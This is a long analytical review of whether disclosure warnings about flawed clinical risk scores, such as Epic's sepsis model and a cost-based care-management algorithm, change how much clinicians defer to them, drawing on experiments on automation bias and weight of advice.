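# Disclosure warnings and clinicians' deference to automated risk scores

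## Risk scores, their documented flaws and the case for warning clinicians

An automated risk score is a number or category that software computes from a patient's data to estimate the chance of a condition or outcome. Hospitals use these scores to look for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs), to spot patients who are getting worse on the ward, and to choose who receives extra care. Independent researchers have found that some widely used scores are unreliable or work worse for some groups of patients. A hospital that keeps using such a score can at least tell its clinicians about the flaw. Few researchers have tested whether practising clinicians then defer less to the score, and whether they do so in the right cases.

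### How a score reaches the clinician

The Epic Sepsis Model, which is part of the electronic health record that Epic Systems sells to hospitals, is a typical case. The software uses vital signs, laboratory values and other entries in the record to recalculate a patient's score every 15 minutes (MedCity News, 2021). In the current version, as described in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), scores run from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

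A clinician may see the score as a number, a colour band, or an alert that appears once the score passes a threshold. These displays differ in salience, meaning how strongly they draw attention to the score. Each health system picks its own alert threshold, and a lower threshold misses fewer patients but produces more alerts.

Before a clinician makes a decision, the vendor has already shaped it by choosing what to predict and from which data, and the hospital has shaped it by setting the threshold and the display. Some decisions never reach a clinician. In the care-management programme studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor some background data and a prompt to consider enrolling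 them. A warning to doctors could influence how they responded to that prompt, but not the automatic identification.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Care-management programmes give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who gets them. Tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year in the United States, according to industry estimates.

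Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, the inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had worse measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

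The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its bias came from its target, because the developers had trained it to predict medical costs on the plausible assumption that sicker patients cost more. The score predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in it. The score therefore understated Black patients' illness relative to White patients', and anyone who checked it only against costs would have found little wrong.

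To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer list, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The proportion of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) rightly stresses that this increase was modelled and not measured in practice.

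The same data suggest how doctors used the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, and the researchers found that the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors' role is hard to isolate, but at most they corrected a small share of the bias. They made these decisions years before the audit was published.

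The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and again found that, at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients, an excess of 48,772. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84% to 7,758 in a test. The 2019 paper describes a plan to include such improvements in a future version of the product but does not report that hospitals received that version.

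### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They checked its scores against 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had put it between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

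At a threshold score of 6, alerts appeared in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the alerts missed 1,709 of them (67%). About one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. The score identified only 183 cases of sepsis that clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, where an alert could have helped.

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which inflates false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That objection does not undermine the main results, because the AUC does not depend on any threshold and a higher threshold would have missed still more patients. The dispute over how to define sepsis has more substance. One of the researchers accepted, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than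 claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a further problem, which researchers there found when they re-examined the model on 77,000 adults. When they used only scores from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, accuracy fell to about 53%, HealthITAnalytics reported, which is close to guessing. The team suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. If so, a doctor who treats the score as a second opinion may be relying on a measure of her own suspicion.

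Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built with a different method and adjustable to each hospital's patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it prospectively on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. False alarms were still common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so the same score means something different at different hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues counted about 24 false alerts for every true one, but they tested the version without local adjustment and judged each prediction separately instead of taking the highest score per stay.

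By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations still ran the original model in August 2025, while 95 ran the new one.

### Deference, automation bias and anchoring

Take a man of 74 on the second day after bowel surgery. He has a temperature of 38.0 °C and a pulse of 102, and his blood pressure is normal. The ward doctor thinks the operation explains the fever and puts the chance of sepsis at 10%. Then she opens his record and sees a risk score of 60%. (The score is invented and, unlike Epic's, expresses a probability.)

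Suppose she raises her estimate to 40% because of the score. She is then showing deference, which means moving one's judgement towards the score, or leaving it in line with the score, because of the score. Researchers often express deference as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. She has moved 30 of the 50 points between her first estimate and the score, so the weight of advice is 0.6. Deference is not in itself a mistake, and it may save the man's life if he has sepsis. If he does not, and she starts a treatment that she had rightly judged unnecessary, the result is a negative consultation, in which a correct first judgement becomes wrong after the clinician sees the system's output.

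Sánchez traces the concept of automation bias to aviation research and defines it as the neglect of contrary information. The doctor would show this bias if the man's blood tests were clear evidence against sepsis and she left them unread, or read them and set them aside, because his score was high. Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, use the term more loosely for any excessive reliance on AI. The narrower sense is more useful here because it excludes cases where a doctor defers to a score after careful checking.

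A risk score can anchor a doctor's estimate even if she doesn't trust it. Suppose she sees a score of 60%, then learns from a colleague that it belongs to the patient in the next bed. She discards it and thinks again, but the number still raises her estimate to 20%, when she would otherwise have said 10%.

Different kinds of deference can look alike from the outside, since all of them end in an estimate closer to the score, but a warning may not affect them all equally. It gives the doctor a reason to trust the score less, and anchoring does not depend on trust. The goal of a warning is appropriate reliance, which means following the score when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A doctor who reacts to a warning by ignoring every score defers less but may treat her patients no better.

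### Kinds of disclosure warning

A disclosure warning is any statement to the user that a score can be wrong, or about how often or for whom it is wrong. The sample sentences below are illustrations based on the studies above.

| Kind | What it covers | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability warning | Errors overall, as a figure or a general caution | "About one sepsis alert in eight is correct, and the alerts miss two in three patients with sepsis." |
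| Disparity warning | Weaker performance for a named group of patients | "This score underestimates illness in Black patients." |
| Case-level signal | Doubt about the output for this particular patient | "No blood count yet: this patient's score is unreliable." |

The blood-count example reflects a real limit of Epic's second version. Epic advises against using that version's scores in the first hour of evaluation when no complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues (2026) therefore had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

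### The argument for warnings

The case for warning clinicians is that they cannot see a score's flaws for themselves. They see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez notes, and nobody can judge from single patients how a score performs across a population. A doctor could work beside the care-management algorithm for years without noticing that her Black patients were sicker than their scores implied. Repairing the score is the more direct remedy, but it depends on the vendor and can take years to reach every hospital, whereas a warning costs little and can go out at once. Ueda and colleagues write that clinicians who are aware of AI biases can avoid overreliance, and legal duties to disclose a tool's limits rest on much the same hope.

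The argument for warning clinicians has five premises, and a warning works as intended only where all five hold. If each premise held independently in four out of five cases, the warning would work in about one case in three.

1. The clinician notices the warning. It may sit on the alert, behind a link or in a training course months earlier. If it sits on the alert, it appears only when the alert does, and a patient whose score stays below the threshold triggers neither.

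2. The clinician understands it. In the sample reliability warning, "one in eight" is a share of alerts and "two in three" is a share of patients with sepsis. A reader who confuses them will misjudge what an alert is worth.

3. The clinician takes it to apply to this patient. An error rate describes thousands of people. The doctor has to accept that it bears on the man in front of her, even when his score looks plausible.

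4. The clinician corrects in the right direction and by the right amount. For a Black patient in the care-management programme, the estimate of need should go up, but the sample sentence gives no hint of how far. For the first Epic model the Michigan figures allow a calculation. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of all hospitalisations, in 12% of those with an alert and in 5% of those without. An alert therefore deserved a little weight, and its absence very little comfort. Some warnings give no direction at all: Tuttle and colleagues found that the second version separates patients over 69 less well (AUC 0.75, against 0.86 overall), which tells a doctor to be less certain but not whether to move her estimate up or down.

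5. The clinician still does all this under working conditions. The score changes every 15 minutes, most alerts are false, and other patients are waiting. The correction has to survive the twentieth alert of a night shift as well as the first.

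## How deference is measured, and how large it is without a warning

To find out whether a warning changes what doctors do, a hospital needs a measure of deference and a baseline figure for doctors who have had no warning. Experimenters often get both by asking a participant for an estimate, showing her the advice, and asking her again.

### Weight of advice

The weight of advice compares the two answers:

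weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a second doctor puts the surgical patient's chance of sepsis at 20% and then sees a risk score of 60%. If she settles on 40%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the score, so her weight of advice is 0.5. If she settles on 28%, she has moved 8 of the 40 points, so it is 0.2. A doctor who ignores the score has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it has a weight of 1.

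The right weight depends on how good the score is. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, point out that averaging the two estimates gives the most accurate result when adviser and judge come from the same population. Averaging means a weight of 0.5. The reasoning extends to unequal sources. If the doctor's errors and the score's errors are independent, and neither source leans high or low, the best weight is

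best weight = D² / (D² + S²)

where D is the typical size of the doctor's error and S that of the score's. Equal errors give 0.5. If the score's errors are twice as large as the doctor's, the best weight falls to 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. The doctor who stopped at 28% would then have treated a poor score correctly, but she would have given too little weight to a good one. A reliability warning is in effect an attempt to tell her how large S is.

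The measure becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. A doctor who starts at 58%, sees a score of 60% and ends at 63% has a weight of 2.5. Researchers usually reduce values above 1 to 1, raise negative values to 0, and drop any case in which the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula would then divide by zero. Pálfi and colleagues adjusted 3% of their responses in this way and dropped 7%. The dropped cases can still involve deference, because a doctor may stop looking for contrary evidence when the score matches her estimate.

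The formula also needs a first estimate, and on a ward the score may be on the screen before the doctor has formed one. And it doesn't measure whether the score changes her treatment. If she starts antibiotics once the risk reaches 10%, moving her estimate from 20% to 40% makes no practical difference.

### Measures for yes-or-no decisions

When the decision is yes or no, researchers measure the switching rate, which is the share of cases in which a participant changes her answer after seeing the system's output. This rate combines switches from right to wrong, called negative consultations, with switches from wrong to right.

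In some experiments participants see the advice from the start, so there is no first answer to compare. Researchers instead compare accuracy when the system is right with accuracy when it is wrong. The gap includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm from bad advice. If readers get 60% of X-rays right on their own, 80% with good advice and 40% with bad advice, the gap is 40 points, but bad advice has lowered their accuracy by only 20. Measuring the harm separately requires a group that works without advice.

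Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians. For example, a sepsis score might prompt a doctor to return to the bedside without changing her estimate of the risk. Her weight of advice would be 0, but the patient might still have benefited from the visit.

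### Why less deference can mean worse decisions

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases where the clinician and the score disagree, the score is right in 70 and the clinician's own answer is right in the other 30. The table compares the same clinician without a warning and after two different warnings.

| Situation | Follows the score when it is right | Follows it when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
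|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 90% | 63 + 3 = 66 |
| Warning that cuts following throughout | 60% | 60% | 42 + 12 = 54 |
| Warning that cuts following mainly where the score is wrong | 85% | 40% | 59.5 + 18 = 77.5 |

The first warning lowers the overall rate of following the score from 90% to 60%, while the second lowers it only to 71.5%. Anyone who measured deference alone would therefore choose the first warning, and would lose 12 correct decisions in every 100. The second warning adds 11.5, which brings the clinician above the 70 she would get right by always following the score.

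Each percentage-point drop in how often clinicians follow the score leads to 0.7 fewer correct decisions in the 70 cases where it is right and 0.3 more in the 30 where it is wrong. A warning therefore increases the total number of correct decisions only if it reduces following of wrong output by more than two and a third times as many percentage points as it reduces following of right output.

Blanket distrust helps when the score is worse. If the score were right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements, following it 90% of the time would give 34 correct decisions, and following it 60% of the time would give 46. The effect of distrust therefore depends on how often the score is right when the clinician disagrees with it. A vendor's accuracy figure does not measure this, because it also covers the cases in which they agree. The example also counts all errors as equal, although a missed sepsis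 can do far more harm than an unnecessary blood test.

### How far clinicians move towards a score

Pálfi and colleagues gave 157 general practitioners in the UK 20 written cases each, describing invented patients with symptoms that could point to bowel cancer. For each case, the doctors estimated how many of 100 such patients would have cancer. They then saw the figure from QCancer, a validated risk calculator available in the software of British practices, and typed in a final estimate. They had to retype their first estimate even if they were keeping it, so that keeping it would not be an easy way to save effort.

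The doctors' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and the doctors then moved about 10 points towards the calculator's figure. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, which is high for this kind of research. In earlier experiments, which mostly recruited students for tasks such as general-knowledge questions, people gave human advice a weight well below 0.5 and often gave algorithms little more.

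Second thoughts alone can hardly explain the movement toward the calculator's estimate, because they would also have moved some responses away from it, and only 9 of 3,140 moved that way.

Responses varied widely around the average. Doctors did not change their estimates in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's figure in 27%. Only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A warning could lower the average by persuading some adopters to ignore the score or by persuading all of them to give it slightly less weight, and these would be very different outcomes for patients.

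Doctors' own accounts of how much they defer to an algorithm are unreliable. In an earlier interview study that Pálfi and colleagues cite, experienced general practitioners said they ignored the algorithm when it conflicted with their judgement. But the 157 doctors moved their estimates further towards the algorithm's score when it differed more from their own, by about two thirds of a point for each extra point of difference. This effect weakened only slightly when the difference was large.

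Half the doctors had first read a description of the calculator, which said that researchers had built it from the records of 2.5 million patients and that it distinguished cancer patients from others correctly about 90% of the time. Reading the description made no significant difference to how far doctors moved (0.4 of a point, P = 0.64). This finding is only an indirect guide to the effect of warnings, because the description was favourable. Doctors who had not read it may already have assumed that the calculator was good, and a warning would contradict that assumption rather than confirm it.

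In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative-care professionals, mostly doctors and nurses in British hospices, to estimate the chance that each of five patients would survive two weeks. Everyone received the same advice, which a prognostic model had produced. One group was told that it came from the model, and the other that it came from a clinician of a different profession. The mean weight of advice was 0.44 with the algorithm label and 0.31 with the clinician label. The gap did not vary with years of experience.

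The researchers had told the algorithm group that the tool was as accurate as a doctor or nurse, which made a weight near 0.5 reasonable. They gave the other group no such assurance, so part of the difference may reflect the assurance rather than a preference for algorithms.

### When the advice is wrong

Both studies used validated tools, so a clinician who moved her estimate towards the advice was probably improving it. The harm from deference shows up only when the advice is wrong.

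*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases. However, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare, note that most research finds better overall performance with decision support, although people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces.

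*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* reports a radiography experiment in which participants, some of them students, interpreted images before and after seeing the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the areas behind it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was not. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points). At those rates, a student's accuracy improves on average if the AI is right in more than about 42% of cases. Students improved by 4.4 points overall but got worse on images that showed disease.

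Larger gaps appear where readers see the suggestion from the start. Sánchez reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists received AI suggestions and 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced readers were correct 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Experience clearly helped readers resist wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong. Because the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, these gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

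Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a similar test on chest X-rays with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, recruited through hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each participant judged eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 38% better. The stated source did not significantly affect accuracy.

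Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice, as did 42% of the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues call these participants susceptible. The label is too strong for some of them, since each participant had only two such cases and the study had no unaided group. A physician may have missed a hard finding even without the advice. Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected all the inaccurate advice they received.

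In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but they followed inaccurate advice to the wrong diagnosis just as often whichever source was named. A warning may therefore make doctors more sceptical on a questionnaire without changing their diagnoses. The experiment varied the named source and the accuracy of the advice, but no group received a warning, so it cannot show whether physicians follow an AI they know to be unreliable.

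### Automation bias or plain misinformation

Physicians trained to use AI also did worse when its advice was faulty. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a trial with physicians in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

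Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 points. If the planted errors did no damage in the three sound cases, the loss in the three faulty ones was about 28 points. The trial does not show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it. (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, went on to test nudges against the effect.)

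Zwaan and colleagues replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. The objection is reasonable, because a physician who reads a false statement in a textbook will also diagnose worse than one who reads a true statement, and that isn't a bias towards textbooks. To show automation bias in the narrow sense, an experiment has to show that people check automated output less than they should, or less than they would check another source. The trial could show neither, because it compared wrong advice with right advice from the same chatbot.

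Other experiments do not settle the dispute. In the chest X-ray study, wrong advice did as much damage when it was attributed to a radiologist as when it was attributed to an AI, which fits the view of Zwaan and colleagues. In the palliative-care trial, advice carried more weight when it was labelled as an algorithm's, though the two groups had been told different things about accuracy. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites research that provides some evidence for the narrower kind of bias. Participants in that research followed faulty automation even after opening information that showed it was wrong.

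The reason a doctor gave the wrong treatment matters for the design of a warning, even though the harm to the patient is the same. A warning can immediately help a doctor who was misinformed and had no reason to doubt the source, but a doctor who didn't take in contrary evidence already on her screen needs something that makes her check.

### Whether doctors learn from a score's errors

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors can learn from experience, without a warning, which scores to distrust. The researchers ran two experiments with a total of 223 participants, whom they recruited online, and had only their word that they were physicians. Each participant saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The participant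 decided whether to give each patient the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and to 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer for both was 50.

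The physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look right. At those rates of treatment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and about 48% of the others, because more of the first group had received the drug. To notice this, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often. Real scores can mislead physicians in the same way whenever a high score brings more care and that care improves the outcome.

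That explanation does not cover the second experiment, with 118 physicians, in which 70% of patients recovered, regardless of their label or whether they had the drug. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer for both was zero.

After the last patient, the 105 physicians in the first experiment also rated the reliability of the AI's classification, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Those who rated it higher did not follow the labels noticeably more than those who rated it lower. This is some evidence against the assumption behind warnings that doctors who trust a score less will also follow it less. But the physicians gave their ratings after making their decisions, and a single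 question is a rough measure of trust.

The task was also far from clinical work. The physicians had no history, examination or test results to set against the label, so it was sensible to start by following it. Their mistake was to keep believing it after seeing dozens of outcomes. Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether the system had been validated, and suspect that most assumed it had. They think physicians might have taken the recoveries more seriously if the system had been marked "experimental", but neither experiment tested this.

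## Warnings that a score is sometimes wrong

A reliability warning is the easiest disclosure warning to write, because its author needs to know only that the score makes mistakes, not where it makes them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested a stated error rate and a general caution in three experiments with 616 students and online participants. The participants had no clinical expertise, so the results are only indirect evidence about doctors.

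### An AI that always erred on the same samples

The participants played clinicians looking for a fictitious disease. They saw images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Half the participants had to call a sample positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half if most were light. The share of dark cells ranged from 20% to 80%, so some samples were obvious and others needed a careful look.

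After a practice round with feedback, participants classified 60 samples while a supposed AI displayed a coloured label, "positive" or "negative", above each one. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for ten. The mislabelled samples all had 40% dark cells in the first experiment and 60% in the other two. In the first experiment, the researchers kept these samples out of the opening trials so that participants would not immediately lose faith in the AI. After the 60 samples, participants classified another 25 without the AI. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer.

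Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had already used this task without any warning. In their two online experiments, people working alone misclassified 6% or 7% of the critical samples, while people working with the AI misclassified 35% and 37%. Many kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was removed, which the researchers call inheriting its bias. Error rates were then 18% in one experiment and 33% in the other.

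Skill at the task did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. One group first classified 40 samples alone and got 7% of the critical ones wrong, but got 37% wrong once the AI was on. In that experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed some of the AI's mistakes, so the errors were not simply a failure to notice them. When the AI was right, it could help only a little because people already made few errors. On the hardest of those samples, the error rate fell from between 2% and 4% without the AI to 1% or less with it.

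Something similar may happen to clinicians. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024), in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians guessed and adopted the model's criteria. A warning might therefore have to protect patients whom the software never scores.

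### Three experiments with a warning

In the first of the 2026 experiments, 175 university students read one of three introductions to the AI. Every version explained that the system offers recommendations to help doctors classify tissue samples. One group also read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", and another that "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct". The two sentences carry the same information. (The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded for simplicity.)

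In the second experiment, 198 online participants read that AI systems for diagnosis can help reduce human error. About half of them also read that these systems are "not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment repeated this comparison with 243 new participants, including an extra group who read the caution but worked without the AI.

The table shows how often each group misclassified the critical samples, first with the AI on and then with it off. The last column covers the mirror-image samples, in which the other colour had the same narrow majority and the AI was right. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

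| Group | AI on and wrong | Same type of sample, AI off | AI on and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Experiment 1: no figure | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| Experiment 2: caution | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Experiment 2: no caution | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Experiment 3: caution | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: no caution | 35% | 24% | 3% |
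| Experiment 3: caution, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% | 13% |

For the group that never had the AI, the columns simply refer to the same samples at the same stages of the task.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the risk of error protected people more than stressing accuracy did. The averages are consistent with this conclusion, but the statistical support is weak.

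The researchers divided the critical samples into three blocks of five, with the AI on in two blocks and off in one. The only significant difference between groups within a block was in the second, where students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than students who had read no figure (P = 0.022). The two framings did not differ reliably in any block (P = 0.997 in the second). Students who had read "80% correct" did not differ reliably from those who had read no figure either.

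With the AI off, the groups did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that either message kept students from adopting the AI's bias. It also found no effect on the samples without a right answer. The three groups classified between 45% and 54% of these in the direction of the AI's earlier mistakes.

A further analysis weakens the result. Students followed the AI's mistakes more often in the version of the task where those mistakes were false positives (healthy tissue called diseased). When the researchers included task version as a variable, the differences between the three groups were not significant, either with the AI on (P = 0.068) or with it off (P = 0.13). Their view that this does not compromise the main result is generous.

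Students who had not read an error rate made more errors in the second block than in the first, while both informed groups stayed roughly level. Stating an error rate may help mainly by keeping people from growing careless as the task goes on, rather than by making them sceptical at the start.

At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those given no figure estimated 22% on average, closer to the truth than the 27% in the "20% wrong" group and the 35% in the "80% correct" group. Answers in the "80% correct" group varied widely, and some students may have given the accuracy figure by mistake. The students given no figure therefore had a fair idea of the error rate by the end, yet they had followed the AI's mistakes more often than the other groups, so a more accurate figure would hardly have helped them. The evidence against the AI's label was on the screen, so their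 errors come close to automation bias in the narrow sense.

### A general caution

The second experiment gave a clearer result. Participants who had read the caution made fewer errors on the critical samples (P = 0.005), and this advantage did not change significantly from block to block, even after the AI was removed. More of them also reported noticing mistakes by the AI (93%, against 82%). But the other group had read only the favourable half of the message, and that praise may have caused part of the gap by raising their deference.

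The third experiment used the same message, which had almost no benefit while the AI was on. Participants misclassified 32% of the critical samples with the caution and 35% without it. With the AI off, they misclassified 15% with the caution and 24% without it, a wider gap but still not significant.

Vicente and Matute nonetheless report that the third experiment replicated the protective effect, because once the AI was off, the group without the caution still made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, whereas the group with the caution did not. This is weak evidence, since that pattern can occur even when the cautioned and uncautioned groups hardly differ from each other. The relevant test of the warning is a direct comparison between those two groups.

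The two experiments used the same caution and nearly the same procedure, so combining them gives a better estimate than either alone. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the caution reduced errors on the critical samples by about 9 percentage points with the AI on (margin of error about 8 points) and by about 12 with it off (margin about 6). The caution probably helps in this task, but not nearly enough. In the third experiment, people who had read the caution and then used the AI still made eight times as many errors on the critical samples as people who worked alone.

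Distraction may explain why a warning about an AI would help more once the AI is off. In their 2023 paper, Vicente and Matute suggest that the coloured labels drew more attention than the tissue, which took effort to examine. If so, the label on every sample would also distract participants from a warning given several minutes earlier, and they would have less to distract them once the labels disappeared.

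The researchers also looked at whether people respond differently to false alarms and missed disease. In the second experiment, participants without the caution followed 35% of the AI's false positives and 24% of its false negatives. With the caution, they followed 15% and 19%. The drop was larger for false positives, but the difference between the two drops was not significant, and the third experiment did not confirm it. The participants also had no patients at risk, and doctors may weigh a missed case of sepsis quite differently from an unnecessary antibiotic.

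### What a warning costs when the advice is right

In the first two experiments, the warnings did no visible harm when the AI was right. Students who had read "20% wrong" misclassified 7% of the mirror-image samples, compared with 5% for those who had read no figure. The caution in the second experiment made no difference. Errors on the easier samples stayed at or near zero throughout.

The third experiment is more informative because it included people who worked without the AI. They misclassified 13% of the mirror-image samples, so correct advice could reduce errors. People who received that advice misclassified 3% without the caution and 5% with it. This 2-point difference could easily be chance, but it is almost as large as the 3-point drop in errors with the caution where the AI was wrong. Both groups with the AI classified about 94% of all 60 samples correctly.

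In the tissue task, people who worked alone got about 97% right, while the AI got only 83% right. Participants would therefore have done best to ignore the AI, and a warning that made them do so would have looked like a complete success. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, ignoring the score led to worse decisions because the score was usually right. The tissue task cannot show whether a reliability warning leads doctors to rely appropriately on a score that is more accurate than they are.

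Whether a doctor should defer to a score with a known error rate depends on her own error rate. Suppose a score gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80% of cases, the doctor is right in 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when she is right and the score is wrong (0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of cases) or when she is wrong and the score is right (0.3 × 0.8 = 24%). She is therefore right in 14 of every 38 disagreements (37%) and should usually defer to the score, even though she knows it is wrong one time in five. If she is right in 90% of cases, the same calculation gives 18 of every 26 disagreements (69%), and she should usually keep her own answer.

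The warning "20% of the recommendations are wrong" should lead some doctors to defer to the score and others to resist it, depending on how often they are wrong themselves. Few doctors know their own error rate for a given diagnosis, so those told only the score's rate have to guess how the two compare. The students had at least some feedback on their accuracy from the practice round.

### Earlier experiments on disclosed error rates

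People judge the same fact differently when its wording changes. In studies that Vicente and Matute cite, physicians were more likely to choose an operation when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate. The wording of an error rate probably sometimes affects their judgment too.

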